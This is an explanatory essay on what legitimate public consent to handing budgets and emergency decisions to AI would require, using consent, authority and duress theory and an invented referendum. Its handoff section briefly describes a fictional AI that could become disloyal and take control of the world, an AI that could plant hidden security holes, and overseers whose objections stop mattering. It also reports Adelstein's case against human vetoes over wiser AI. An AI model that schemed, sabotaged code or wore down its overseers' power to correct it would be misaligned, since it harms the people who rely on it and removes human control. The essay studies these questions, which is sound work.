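# What Legitimate Public Consent to Handing Decisions to AI Would Require

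## What public consent means and what would be handed to AI

Public consent is a population's agreement to how it is governed. John Locke argued in the 17th century that nobody can come under another person's political power without agreeing to it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) traces the idea that consent makes a government rightful to about that time. A public could now vote to let AI systems make decisions that people and their governments make today, or those decisions could gradually pass to AI without a vote.

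In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The ban would stay until there is "strong public buy-in" and scientists broadly agree that the work is safe. More than 134,000 people have signed the statement. "Buy-in" could mean that the public has given its permission, or only that most people have stopped objecting, which is much easier to get.

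### Permission and authority

A surgeon has a duty not to cut a patient, and the patient releases the surgeon from that duty by agreeing to surgery. In *Consent*, the philosopher Tom Dougherty (2021) describes permissive consent in general as releasing people from duties.

The release covers only what the patient agreed to. In January 1908 Mary Schloendorff went into a New York hospital with a stomach complaint, and the doctors found a lump. By her account, she agreed to an examination under ether and told a doctor, a nurse and the man giving the gas that there must be no operation. The surgeons removed a tumour while she was unconscious. She then developed gangrene and lost some of her fingers. The doctors disputed her story, but in *Schloendorff v. Society of New York Hospital* (1914) the New York Court of Appeals had to take it as true for the appeal. Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that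 a surgeon who operates without consent "commits an assault", and her consent to the ether did not extend to the operation. She still lost the case, because she had sued the hospital and the court held that the wrong was the surgeons' own.

Suppose a patient tells her surgeon to do whatever seems best. She has let the surgeon choose which acts to perform, which is much broader than permitting one of them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, bioethicists usually disapprove of such open-ended consent. They are less troubled when the patient asks the doctor to decide for her until she wants control back. This second arrangement is delegation, which means giving someone else the power to decide while keeping the power to take it back. Giving up the power permanently is alienation. Citizens of democracies routinely delegate decisions to representatives, but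 they are not allowed to sign away their right to vote.

Political authority goes further than the permission given to a surgeon with a free hand. The surgeon may act on the patient, but the patient has no duty to obey him. A government with authority can impose new duties on people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* sets out the usual view that these duties do not depend on the merits of each command. A taxpayer owes the tax because the legislature set it, even if she thinks the rate is silly. The entry contrasts authority with force that is merely justified. An army that occupies a territory in a just war may be right to coerce the inhabitants, who may be equally right to try to escape.

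A public that gave an AI system authority over taxes would be agreeing in advance to owe whatever the system decided, which is quite different from signing a surgical consent form. Elected governments already do something similar when they hand binding decisions to central banks and constitutional courts. Rost (2026), in *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance*, says these arrangements succeed because a legislature or an electorate can monitor the institution, judge its performance and revoke its powers.

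### When consent is valid

Valid consent is consent that succeeds in giving the permission or the authority. Philosophers argue over the details, but the usual conditions are these:

1. The person who consents is entitled to decide the matter, so a neighbour's signature is no use to the surgeon.
2. She is free of duress, which is pressure, typically a penalty for refusing, of a kind that can make consent invalid.
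3. She knows enough about what she is agreeing to, including the main risks and the alternatives.
4. She actually gives a sign of consent, such as a signature, a vote or, in a clinic, an arm held out for the needle.

In the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consent* (1998), A. John Simmons adds that the person must be mentally competent and must intend to consent, and that the content of the agreement must be acceptable. Most legal systems, for instance, will not enforce an agreement to become a slave.

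To Simmons, a majority's authority over a person seems to depend on that person having personally agreed to majority rule, and he thinks ancestors could not have consented for their descendants. If he is right, a referendum on AI, or on anything else, cannot bind the people who voted No unless they had earlier agreed to abide by such votes. Many democratic theorists reject this view.

Of the four conditions, a referendum most easily meets the fourth, at least for those who vote Yes, because a marked ballot is about as clear a sign of agreement as possible. The other three depend on things that can't be learned by counting ballots.

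### Legitimacy and acceptance

Legitimacy is the moral right to make decisions for others. Social scientists often follow the sociologist Max Weber and use the word differently, to mean that people believe the authority over them is rightful. Acceptance is a weaker condition than either. People accept an arrangement when they go along with it, whether from conviction, habit or fear, or because they never noticed a change.

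Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, argue that people who write about automated decisions, such as screening job applicants or informing pretrial detention, keep confusing the moral right to make those decisions with the public's belief in that right. They cite a passage by the researcher danah boyd, who traces the legitimacy of data to a shared belief that the data are sound. Someone who calls police use of facial recognition illegitimate is making a claim about the police, and a poll showing wide approval would not refute that claim, as it could if legitimacy were a matter of public belief.

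Public belief can also be wrong. Volkswagen and Enron both had good reputations until their misconduct came out. Stone and Mittelstadt think automated systems make such mistakes more likely. People rarely re-examine an institution they deal with every day, and a computed answer looks objective. Companies also tend to keep how their systems work secret, so even a suspicious public has little evidence to examine.

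Stone and Mittelstadt's charge of confusion holds up, though some of their evidence is weak. They admit that they often cannot tell whether an author has confused belief in an authority's legitimacy with its right to rule or is only studying the belief, which makes it hard to say how common the confusion is. One of their examples, by Waldman and Martin, asks when the public perceives algorithmic decisions as legitimate, which is a reasonable question about belief. *AI and the Social Contract* (Chung and Schiff, 2025), published the year after Stone and Mittelstadt's paper, is a clearer case of the confusion. It defines "subjective legitimacy" as a citizen's belief that a system of authority is justified, but shortly afterwards describes it as concerning the justification itself.

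Some philosophers do not separate consent from approval so sharply. *Legitimacy as Affirmation* defends the view that citizens who affirm their state in effect license it to use force against them, even though they have not strictly consented. On this view, public approval would have some moral weight of its own, but people who are resigned to a system, or do not know that it exists, would not count as affirming it.

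Stone and Mittelstadt consider consent workable only where the stakes are low, because people seldom understand automated systems and often have no reasonable way to avoid them. For higher-stakes uses they favour democratic authorisation, in which citizens with equal influence decide who holds a power and within what limits. A referendum can be seen as either millions of separate consents given on the same day or a single decision by a body of equals, which also binds the losing side.

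### Trust handoff and decision handoff

In such a vote, people could hand two different things to AI systems. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project and co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, separated them in *Types of Handoff to AIs*, a rough draft he posted for comment in March 2026.

In a trust handoff, AI systems could do people grave harm if they chose to, and people rely on them not to. Kokotajlo's small example is a programmer who lets Anthropic's Claude write most of a codebase. Claude could plant security holes that the programmer would never spot, but it probably won't. The large example comes from *AI 2027*, in which thousands of copies of a fictional system, Agent-4, run in a company's datacenters, help secure the network they run on, and advise the company's leaders. The company then assigns Agent-4 to design its own successor. If Agent-4 is disloyal, it and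 its descendants quite plausibly end up controlling the whole world.

In a decision handoff, AI systems make the decisions in practice, even if people formally approve them. In the small case, the same programmer has, a little later, stopped thinking about file structures and presses a key to accept whatever Claude suggests unless it is obviously insane. In the large case, also from *AI 2027*, large numbers of superintelligent systems answer to a human Oversight Committee. They negotiate a complex treaty with their Chinese counterpart and put it into effect without objection from the committee. Its past objections only wasted time, because each time the AI patiently explained the mistake and the members ended up agreeing.

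Kokotajlo compares this to a child king who leaves the kingdom to his grand vizier. The king's word is still law, but anyone who wants to predict whether the kingdom will invade its neighbour or reform its taxes should study the vizier's mind and mostly ignore the king's.

The child king's case is relevant to consent because his legal position never changed. A decision is handed off when someone else really makes it, and this can happen with every law still in force and every signature in place, without anyone asking the kingdom's people.

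One kind of handoff can happen without the other. AI systems might make all the important decisions but be guarded closely enough that they couldn't seize power, although Kokotajlo finds this hard to picture. He expects trust handoff to come first, possibly long before the other kind.

One commenter on the draft found both terms "slippery". The commenter noted that a company's employees could wreck it if they all decided to, yet it would be odd to say the shareholders had handed trust to them. The commenter also pointed out an inconsistency in Kokotajlo's position. He had suggested that AI systems watching one another might let humanity avoid trust handoff forever, but then described something very similar as one end of the trust handoff spectrum. The commenter worried that people would argue for the mild claim that any automated economy involves some exposure to AI, and then act as if they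 had shown that a really risky handoff was inevitable. The commenter preferred to ask how much oversight there is, and whether one AI holds power or many competing AIs do.

Kokotajlo had already called the two kinds of handoff "spectra rather than binaries". He replied that he was now somewhat dissatisfied with the terms and would like to hear alternatives, though he did not think they were unfalsifiable. The objection is serious for anyone who wants to date a handoff. It matters less for consent, because voters need to know who can check the system and whether those people could stop it in time, not where trust handoff officially begins.

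### An example referendum

In an invented country, the government asks voters one question: should an AI system set the national budget and direct the state's response to emergencies, such as floods and epidemics? Ministers would still sign the documents. During the campaign, ministers tell voters that a rival state has already made the change. The ballot offers only Yes and No, and mentions no end date. Sixty percent of those who vote choose Yes.

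The budget part of this is a decision handoff. The ministers could refuse to sign, but the system would in practice set the budget, so anyone who wanted to forecast next year's taxes would study the system. The emergency part requires far more trust, because there are usually some months in which somebody might notice a bad budget, while an order to open a floodgate does its damage within the hour.

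With that 60%, the voters may have permitted the government to switch the system on, or they may have given it a right to command, so that residents owe whatever tax it sets. It is also unclear who received their consent, since automation can quietly bring new people into power, as Stone and Mittelstadt point out. When American courts adopted COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk, its maker Northpointe gained an influence over pretrial detention that had previously belonged to the state. A Yes vote in the example might empower the ministers, or a software company not named on the ballot. Voters may also have taken the ministers' remark about the rival state either as information or as a warning of what would happen if they refused.

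Suppose one of the other 40%, a woman who voted No, gets an order from the system the following spring to leave her house because a river is rising. She would probably be wise to go, but that doesn't settle whether her neighbours' votes have given her a duty to.

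## Whether good results could replace consent

The woman who voted No may have a duty to leave her house that doesn't depend on her neighbours' votes. If the system predicts the river better than she does, she will do better by following its order than by guessing from the water. On one influential theory of authority, that could be enough to make the order binding on her.

According to the service conception, which the legal philosopher Joseph Raz discusses in *The Problem of Authority*, an authority exists to serve the people it commands by helping them do what they already have good reason to do.

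### Raz's test for authority

Before anyone orders the woman to leave, she has reasons to go. She wants to live, and she shouldn't make rescuers risk their lives for her. Under Raz's normal justification thesis, the system has authority over her if she would act better on those reasons by following its orders than by using her own judgement.

Kirby's *The Service Conception* identifies two more conditions in the theory. The dependence condition requires an authority to base its orders on the reasons people already have, so a system that cleared riverside houses to please a property developer would not meet it. The independence condition exempts matters that people should decide for themselves, even if they decide them badly. A matchmaking program might choose a better husband for the woman than she would, but she would have no duty to marry him.

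Applied to the example referendum, the case for doing without consent runs like this:

1. Residents already have reasons to stay out of danger, pay a fair share of common costs and so on.
2. A decision-maker has authority over people if they would act better on their reasons by following it than by using their own judgement.
3. On budgets and emergencies, the AI system would guide residents better than their own judgement does.
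4. Budgets and emergencies are not matters that people should decide for themselves regardless of the results.
5. So the system has authority over the residents.

The referendum does no work here. If 60% had voted No, the conclusion would be the same.

Raz compares the authority with each person's own judgement, so the system could have authority over one resident but not over a hydrologist next door, who has her own gauge in the river and might do just as well without it. Kirby also finds it hard to tell whether Raz further requires that the person reliably believe the authority passes the test. If he does, a system with an excellent forecasting record would have no authority over people who didn't know about that record.

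A bigger difficulty is that the test is easy to pass. Most people acting alone would manage a national budget badly. An elected parliament, a competent general and the AI system might all do better, and the thesis gives no way to choose among them. *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* argues that the thesis doesn't explain what makes a democratic authority legitimate. Other critics think political authority needs a special bond between rulers and the people they rule, and Raz considers whether consent, or a person's identification with a community, could be that bond.

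A good order may create no authority at all. Maring (2017), in *Occam's Razor and Non-Voluntarist Accounts of Political Authority*, describes a group in a dire emergency where someone seizes control and starts giving orders. The others ought to obey, because she is telling them to do the right things. Some philosophers think this can give her authority without anyone's consent, but Maring argues that all their accounts fail. The flood example gives a reason to doubt them, because a neighbour who shouted the same forecast would give the woman the same reasons to leave without having any authority over her.

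Tax is harder to explain away like this, because nobody owes exactly 23% of their income until someone with the right to set the rate has set it.

### Adelstein's case for handing over

Matthew Adelstein, writing as Bentham's Bulldog (2026), argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that AI systems should eventually make most high-stakes decisions. He worked on the essay as a visiting scholar at the research organisation Forethought and published it in June.

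He expects AI to be more virtuous, smarter and faster than people. Developers can build AI systems with moral aims in mind, whereas evolution shaped people without any moral aim. Superintelligent systems would understand difficult choices better, and technology may move too fast for people to make those choices in time.

Adelstein wants AI systems to revise their values in response to moral argument rather than preserve those of the 21st century. Past societies made terrible moral mistakes, and he thinks it would be suspicious if ours were the first to avoid them. He also thinks it isn't enough for AI to advise and people to decide, and he compares giving people a veto over a wiser AI to giving an amateur a veto over Magnus Carlsen's chess moves. People tend to ignore moral advice that they find strange, and he suspects they would ignore an AI that told them to take the suffering of wild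 animals seriously.

He would not hand decisions to today's systems. Before most critical decisions go to AI, he would look for six things:

- strong evidence that the systems are not secretly scheming, from their behaviour when they could get away with something or from research into their inner workings
- real skill at moral philosophy, which surveys of professional philosophers could help to judge
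- willingness to keep revising their values
- preferences that stay stable unless there is a good reason to change them
- enough intelligence for the decisions in question, with most decisions waiting until AI is immensely superior
- a record of good lower-stakes decisions, such as running a company, and then a period in which high-stakes decisions are made mostly in consultation with AI

All six are facts about the AI or its record. None of them is that anybody has agreed to the handoff.

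Adelstein answers the charge that handoff would disenfranchise people by arguing that keeping humans in charge could disenfranchise far more beings. He expects nearly all future minds to be digital, and he fears that a human government would neglect their interests and deny them a say. One way to hand off would be to give AIs political rights, since their numbers would then let them make nearly all decisions. His argument depends on digital minds existing in enormous numbers and having experiences that can go well or badly. If he is right about both, he has a strong case for enlarging the electorate, but it doesn't follow that anyone may rule without asking the electorate.

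He also offers a compromise, in which humans keep control of the solar system and AI decides what to do with the rest of the universe. This is similar to Raz's independence condition, since people keep the decisions they care about most. The two powers in the example referendum, over a national budget and a flooding river, concern matters on Earth, so both could stay with people under this compromise.

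Finally, he replies that the value of democratic participation may lie only in the decisions it produces. We already elect representatives, we don't let children vote, and nobody thinks people who know nothing about cancer must have a say in which treatments to develop. Even if participation matters for its own sake, he thinks the stakes could outweigh it. He cites an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that digital minds could outnumber humans by a quadrillion to one, though he warns against taking the number too literally. On that scale, he estimates, handoff would in expectation greatly benefit at least billions of beings for every human who lost a say.

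The comparisons don't fully support his conclusion. Voters can remove a representative, and children grow up and get the vote. The public may have no say in which cancer drugs a laboratory develops, but a patient still has to agree before a doctor gives her one. The stakes are astronomical only if the decision concerns the whole future of the universe, so that argument does little to support a government that wants an AI to set next year's fuel duty.

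### Expertise and the right to decide

In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2007) calls inferring authority from expertise the "expert/boss fallacy". Knowing what should be done does not settle who should be in charge. Estlund asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Even a doctor's right to treat a patient comes mainly from the patient's consent.

Stone and Mittelstadt give the example of someone with an excellent investment record who might manage a reckless friend's money far better than the friend does. His skill doesn't entitle him to take over the friend's bank account. They accept, though, that a good purpose can make it permissible to use a power that nobody had the right to hold. The apartheid government of South Africa was illegitimate, but preventing murder was still a good enough reason for it to enforce the law against murder. Similarly, an AI system might be justified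 in opening a floodgate to save a town even if it has no right to control the floodgate.

Estlund requires that rule have a justification acceptable to all "qualified" points of view, not that everyone actually agree to it. This standard leaves out, for example, people who think that their race should rule others, but some mistaken views still qualify. Even if the pope had direct access to God's will, Estlund thinks, it wouldn't follow that a state could coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine. In much the same way, a reasonable person who doubted an AI that really did know the best budget could object to being ruled by it, even though her doubts were wrong.

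This protection gets weaker as doubt becomes less reasonable. Anyone can check a flood forecast against the river a day later, and after 20 years of accurate forecasts, few sensible people would doubt them. A budget can't be checked this way, because people disagree about how much pensions should matter compared with schools. Estlund's objection is therefore much stronger against the budget power than against the emergency power.

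He also thinks the quality of decisions matters. If fairness were all that mattered, a country could replace elections with coin tosses, since nobody has more influence over a coin toss than anyone else. He compares democracy to a jury trial. A properly conducted trial has some tendency to reach the truth, and partly for that reason the jailer must carry out the verdict even when the jury gets it wrong. By the same reasoning, a democratic law can bind people even if an AI would have written a better one.

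In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher builds on Estlund's argument. He uses "algocracy" to mean a system of governance organised by computer algorithms, which limit how people can take part. He argues that legitimate decision-making must allow people to participate in it and understand it, and that growing reliance on algorithms reduces the scope for both. He concludes that this reliance threatens legitimacy even if the results are good.

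Danaher gives the example of an Amazon warehouse, where an algorithm puts each product wherever there is shelf space, so very different items end up side by side. This saves space and time, but the workers can't find anything unless the algorithm plots their route. Danaher fears that small and sensible steps could make public decisions depend on algorithms in the same way. He thinks citizens must be able to examine and challenge the factors a system uses. Knowing its general purpose, for instance that a tax program looks for likely evaders, isn't enough.

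Danaher judges a procedure by both its results and how it treats people. If only results counted, he says, cruelty to a witness could be justified whenever it produced a more accurate verdict. But he also thinks that blocking algorithms would sacrifice real benefits, since they can catch tax evasion that an understaffed agency would miss, and careful design might make them less biased than officials. So even on his view, a loss of participation has to be weighed against better and perhaps fairer decisions.

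Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, replies that opacity doesn't make a government illegitimate by itself, but does when it leads to violations of the public's rights and of rulers' obligations to the public. Because algorithms do not seem to have such obligations, Volkov concludes, standards designed for human rulers may not apply to them. Even if that is true of the software, the ministers in the example still owe the public whatever they owed it before, because they chose the system and sign its budgets.

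### Decisions a society must make itself

The fourth step of the case against consent was that budgets and emergencies are not matters people should decide for themselves. Slater (2025), in *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI*, argues against this idea as it applies to a whole society, using an invented system called Landru, after a computer in *Star Trek*.

Landru proposes policies based on data about the whole population, and nearly everyone agrees they are better than the politicians' own. Politicians begin to copy them. Then a politician departs from Landru's advice, something goes wrong, and the public is outraged. The country holds a referendum and votes to defer to Landru automatically. From then on Landru makes all policy and keeps adjusting to what people want. Slater stipulates that Landru works well, so nobody can object that its laws are bad or unpopular.

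Slater thinks something is still missing, and he illustrates it with an office assistant. If the assistant orders new furniture without being asked, the employer can reasonably feel wronged, even if she would have ordered the same furniture the next day. If she has told the assistant to make all such decisions, the assistant no longer wrongs her, but she may still feel that she has no part in running her own office. For Slater, being autonomous means being responsible for how one's life goes, and a society is autonomous only if it authorises its important decisions.

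Landru won a referendum, but Slater thinks one vote isn't enough, because autonomy depends on how a life goes over a long period. The public must have a regular say and know enough about the policies and the reasons for them to be responsible for the results. He doesn't specify how often, though he mentions a vote every 50 years as an extreme case. An AI could still draft the laws if it explained them in terms that at least some people could understand and pass on, and if the public then had a say.

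Slater's argument is weakest when it moves from a person to a country. A person who authorises a decision lives with the result, but when a country authorises one, 40% of the voters may have opposed it and might not feel that the decision was theirs. Slater acknowledges that it is unclear whether a group can be an agent, and he assumes that personal and group autonomy work alike. Still, his argument explains what could be wrong with the example referendum even if the system governs very well. One Yes vote with no end date would authorise decades of budgets that the voters knew nothing about.

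### Hypothetical consent

If actual consent is so hard to get, perhaps hypothetical consent, the agreement people would give under stated conditions, is enough. Doctors already reason this way when a patient arrives unconscious, using whatever they can learn about her values to judge what she would have wanted. Political philosophers use hypothetical consent more abstractly. They often ask what any rational or reasonable person would accept, and real people's opinions may play little part.

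Ronald Dworkin objected in a 1973 essay on John Rawls that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. Suppose that on Monday a man would have sold a painting for $100 because he didn't know its value. On Tuesday he learns it is valuable. A buyer can't go to court on Wednesday and demand the painting for $100 by arguing that the man would have agreed on Monday.

Dworkin accepted that imagining an agreement can help show that an arrangement is fair. But then the fairness supports the arrangement, and the imagined agreement only helps us notice it. The claim that people would agree to hand a decision to AI if they understood it often means only that handing it over is a good idea. That may be true, but the argument then rests on good results again rather than on consent.

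If the government in the example cancelled the referendum because an extremely accurate model of public opinion predicted that 60% would vote Yes, the result would be the same and ministers would save the cost of a vote. But the public would not have given its consent. The ministers would be in the same position as Slater's assistant ordering furniture, though their decision would change the system of government.

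Hypothetical consent is an even weaker justification for overriding the people who voted No. A doctor guesses at an unconscious patient's wishes because she can't ask. If Mary Schloendorff refused surgery while she was awake, as she claimed, her surgeons could not have overruled her by pointing out that a better-informed patient would have said yes. The 40% also stated their wishes, and if they misunderstood the system, the government could explain it and ask again.

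The idea has a narrower use. If a flood cuts off part of the country and a decision can't wait, the system might reasonably act on what the residents would want, judging by their known views. That would cover only decisions made while nobody could reach them.

### Normative consent

Estlund proposes a different substitute for consent. He starts from the accepted view that some consent is void, as when an owner lets someone take a car because of a death threat, and asks whether a refusal can be void too.

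Suppose a man has helped his neighbour a lot lately, and now badly needs help cleaning out his garage. He asks the neighbour to work under his direction for the day, and it would be wrong for the neighbour to refuse. Estlund thinks the neighbour can't escape the duty to help by wrongly saying no, and is under the man's authority just as if he had agreed. Estlund calls this normative consent.

Estlund limits the idea to authority because, in his view, authority only places a person under a duty and does not interfere with that person's body or property. If the neighbour wrongly refuses to lend his car, the man still may not take it. The man also may not force the neighbour to clean the garage.

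Replacing consent with good results is attractive because most people have never agreed to be governed, which Edmundson (2011) calls the "problem of massive nonconsent". Estlund argues that people would be wrong to refuse the authority of a decent democracy, so it has authority over them whether or not they consented. Edmundson is unconvinced, and argues that consent theories share too few of the virtues of everyday consent to establish a duty to obey the state.

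The emergency half of the referendum is a fairly good case for Estlund's idea. Suppose the system has forecast floods accurately for 20 years, rescue crews need a single plan, and obeying means the woman spends two nights in a school gym. If she refused to accept evacuation orders, rescuers would probably come for her anyway and might drown. Her refusal looks wrong, so on Estlund's account it doesn't free her from the duty to go. But the police would need some further justification to carry her out, perhaps the danger to the rescuers.

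The budget half is a poor case. The woman has a working parliament, and the ballot offered her a system with no end date, possibly run by an unnamed company. She can turn that down without wronging anyone, so her refusal counts. Estlund conjectures that no undemocratic arrangement could convince all qualified points of view that it would serve justice better than democracy. If AI ever proved him wrong, the duty to consent might change, but a bare duty to pay would still be a weak basis for a tax system. Governments also fine people and seize their property, and normative consent doesn't cover that.

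Overriding wrongful refusals also carries a practical danger, because somebody has to decide which refusals are wrongful. If a government made that decision, it could win any referendum by declaring the No votes immoral and discarding them.

### What is left for actual consent

The instrumental argument is probably right about some emergencies. When a system has a long record that outsiders can check, delay would kill people, and obeying is a small burden, residents should follow its orders whether or not they voted for it. Even then, good forecasts alone aren't enough to decide which person or system should hold the power next year, or how much force they may use.

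Actual consent can settle who decides when several candidates are good enough. Two well-built AI systems and a parliament might each propose a different but sensible tax rate, and residents can't obey all three. Because all three candidates have better judgement than the average resident, that advantage doesn't give any of them a special claim to decide, but being chosen by the public might.

Consent also matters for what the budget is meant to achieve. An AI system may be able to calculate exactly how many hospital beds a given tax would pay for, but how many beds would justify a later retirement age depends on what people want from their country. It's hard to see how better calculations could make it unnecessary to ask them.

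Adelstein expects that even a gradual handoff would involve particular moments of choice, such as giving AI control of the legal system. At each one, someone would have to decide whether the system was good enough to meet his conditions. The company that built the system would have an obvious interest in saying yes, and the system's own assurance would be weak evidence until people had some other reason to trust it. A public vote can give the people who would be harmed by a mistake the power to refuse, although it doesn't make anyone an expert on AI.

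## When a threat makes consent invalid

Being able to refuse is worth little if refusing brings punishment. Suppose ministers in the example country had told voters that any district with a No majority would lose its hospital. Even if officials counted every ballot honestly, it would be doubtful whether the Yes votes had given anyone permission.

But nearly every choice has some bad consequences, and political campaigns consist largely of people describing them. Some of these consequences are facts that voters have to take into account, while others make consent invalid. The difference is easiest to see when whoever wants the consent also applies the pressure, because pressure from rival states and companies raises further problems.

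### Threats, offers and baselines

Much of the modern philosophy of coercion starts from Robert Nozick's 1969 article. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on coercion, Nozick holds that one person coerces another when he tries to stop her from doing something by credibly threatening to make her worse off if she does it, and she refrains at least partly to avoid that consequence.

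Threats and offers can have the same structure. A robber will hurt a passer-by unless she hands over her valuables, and a travel agent will withhold a holiday unless a customer pays for it. The words "Your money or your life" could be a robber's threat or a drug company's offer to sell a cure. To tell threats from offers, philosophers compare the result of refusing with a baseline, which is how things would normally go without the proposal. The passer-by would normally keep her valuables and go unharmed, so refusing the robber leaves her worse off than the baseline, while a customer who refuses the travel agent only misses a holiday she wouldn't have got for free anyway.

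Nozick described the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events". That could mean what would happen or what should happen, and the two differ in his best-known example. A slave owner who regularly beats his slave proposes to skip one beating if the slave does something for him. This is an offer compared with what would otherwise happen, but a threat compared with what should happen. When the baselines differ, Nozick used the one the recipient prefers, so he counted the proposal as a threat.

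Preferences can't settle every case, though. Most customers would prefer free electricity, but a company that cuts off people who don't pay their bills isn't coercing them. Alan Wertheimer, whose 1987 book on coercion is still the standard starting point, argued that a proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave someone worse off than she should be, typically because carrying it out would violate her rights. He added that a threat coerces her only if she has no reasonable choice but to give in.

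Garnett (2018), in *Coercion*, adapts two of Wertheimer's examples. A private pharmacist sells a patient urgently needed medicine for $50, a fair price. A publicly funded pharmacist, who is supposed to dispense the same medicine for free, demands a $50 kickback. Both refuse to hand over the medicine without the money, and the patient has little choice but to pay. He could fairly demand his $50 back only in the second case, because only there did he already have a right to the medicine.

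Under Wertheimer's baseline, nobody can identify a threat without first knowing what people are owed, which may be the thing in dispute. The baseline also doesn't quite match how people ordinarily use the word "coercion". Kiener, in *Coercion*, mentions a police officer who tells a suspect to drop his gun or be shot. Many people would call this coercion, although the officer is acting legitimately. But Kiener adds that philosophers who define coercion without moral terms often admit that they can't directly explain when it invalidates consent. "Should" is therefore the better baseline for judging a referendum.

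Comparing a proposal with what would happen otherwise can also mislead, because the person making the proposal may have arranged the alternatives. David Zimmerman imagined an employer who offers a destitute person on an island a job for very low pay. She is better off taking it. But if the employer has been preventing anyone from building a boat, Zimmerman thinks the offer is coercive, because the fair comparison is with how she would be doing without his interference. Similarly, a government has many years before a referendum in which it could block alternatives to handing decisions to AI.

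### Dougherty's cases

In *Why does duress undermine consent?*, Dougherty (2019) tests several explanations against small invented cases. He uses two cases to argue against the obvious explanation, that people under duress don't consent voluntarily.

In a hypothetical case called Boycott, an uncool customer wants to get into the VIP area of a struggling nightclub. He threatens to stop coming if the owner refuses, which would cost the club $1,000 in profit. In a second case, Slander, he instead threatens to spread false rumours that would cost the club the same amount. She lets him in both times. She faces the same loss and makes the same calculation, so she acts equally voluntarily in both cases. Yet her consent is valid in Boycott and invalid in Slander, because he is free to stop coming but not to lie about her club.

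Her consent could be invalid even if the customer weren't trying to manipulate her, as two more cases suggest. In Warning, a man knows that he will lose control and smash a woman's glasses unless she lets him pinch her, and he warns her out of concern. In Reputation, the man says nothing, but a reliable acquaintance tells her that he smashes the glasses of people who refuse. In each case she agrees to the pinch only to save her glasses, and her consent is invalid even though the first man means well and the second may not have meant to influence her. By the same reasoning, if a government cut spending in the districts that opposed it last time, their consent this time may be invalid even if the government makes no threat.

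A threat can invalidate consent even when the harm would fall on someone other than the person consenting. In Distant Bomb, a terrorist will blow up a city centre unless a farmer far away lets the terrorist pinch him. The explosion wouldn't violate the farmer's rights, but he has excellent reasons not to want his refusal to get people killed. Ministers could put similar pressure on healthy, childless voters by threatening to close a children's ward.

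Dougherty's explanation is what he calls the Complaint Principle. Where the person seeking consent is also the source of the pressure, the consent is invalid if:

1. she consents only because he is imposing a penalty on her refusal
2. she has a legitimate complaint against his attaching that penalty to her refusal
3. her complaint is about how the penalty changes her incentives for refusing.

His final version also covers pressure from other people, with an exception for some of those cases.

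The reasoning behind the principle is easiest to follow as an argument after the event. The woman complains about being pinched, and the man replies that she agreed to it. She answers that he wronged her to get her agreement, so he can't use that agreement as a defence.

The condition about incentives excludes irrelevant wrongs. In one of Dougherty's variants, the club owner's spouse threatens a boycott in a setting where the threat humiliates the owner. The owner has been treated badly, but her complaint is about the humiliation, so her consent to let the spouse in is still valid.

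The principle also covers some threats to do things that would be permissible without the demand. Dougherty's example is a blackmailer who has a politician's racist email. He could publish it without wronging the politician, but he may not threaten to publish it to make the politician undress for him. Dougherty admits that he can't fully explain why. This gap is a problem when applying the principle to governments, which have wide discretion over where to put hospitals and army bases. A minister might be legally free to close a base and still act wrongly by threatening to close it to influence a vote.

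Dougherty accepts that he relies on a separate account of which threats wrong people. He denies that this is circular, because whether someone may make a threat is a different question from whether the resulting consent gives that person permission. Still, the principle can't settle a dispute between people who disagree about what the government owes them.

### How strong the pressure must be

Dougherty sets no minimum for how severe a threatened penalty must be to invalidate consent. He would set one for excusing people who do wrong under duress, since we expect them to endure a good deal before they harm somebody else. He sees no reason to expect the same endurance from a person who is only giving consent, and thinks her consent is invalid if she gave it because of the penalty.

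Millum (2013) argues in *Consent Under Pressure* that duress is wrong because it lets one person take control of a decision that belongs to another, and that a weak threat doesn't give enough control to invalidate consent. He imagines a robber who says, "Your money or I mock you!" We would expect the victim to resist, and it would be strange for him to claim later that he had been forced to pay. Millum cites *Kaplan v. Kaplan* (1962), in which an American court held that a wife's threat to publicise her husband's affair was too weak to invalidate a contract.

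A powerful threat does not always invalidate consent, either. In another of Millum's examples, Flora tells her boyfriend Ivan that she will break up with him unless he pays rent. Losing her might be much worse for Ivan than a broken nose, but she has a right to leave, so his consent is valid and the rent he pays is hers.

Kiener's more practical reason for a minimum is that someone threatened with a broken window may have other ways to escape the threat, or may be able to claim compensation afterwards.

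These arguments work well for one robber and one victim, but less well for a referendum. Suppose the ministers threaten to close the public library in any district that votes No. Most adults who disliked the AI system could be expected to vote No anyway, so on Millum's view the Yes voters' consent would probably be valid. But if Yes won by 60% to 40%, it would have lost its majority had one in six of its voters voted No. A threat too weak to control any one person could therefore still decide the result, which is a reason to prefer Dougherty's view for public votes.

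His view is hard to apply here because it invalidates consent only when people give it because of the penalty. Someone who would have voted for the system anyway has given valid consent, whatever the ministers threatened, and after a secret ballot nobody can tell which votes were cast out of fear. It makes more sense to examine the threat than the voters. If the ministers attached an illegitimate penalty to a No vote, and it could plausibly have changed the result, they shouldn't be able to rely on that result.

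### Economic duress and hard bargaining

Courts have long dealt with a similar problem in business. *Economic duress as contextual disqualification* (Kiener and Patterson, 2026) explains that the early common law recognised duress only when the threat was severe, such as loss of life or limb. Judges later extended it to financial pressure. American courts now generally ask whether the other party made a threat or did something similar, whether this was wrongful, and whether it left the victim with no reasonable alternative.

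*Austin Instrument v. Loral* (1971) met this test. A supplier threatened to stop delivering parts unless its customer, which needed them for a government contract, paid more. New York's highest court found duress.

Desperate circumstances don't invalidate consent by themselves. Wertheimer pointed out that people with cancer need to be able to authorise chemotherapy, and declaring their consent invalid because the alternative is death wouldn't help them. Similarly, a public could still validly consent during an epidemic to an AI system that might end it.

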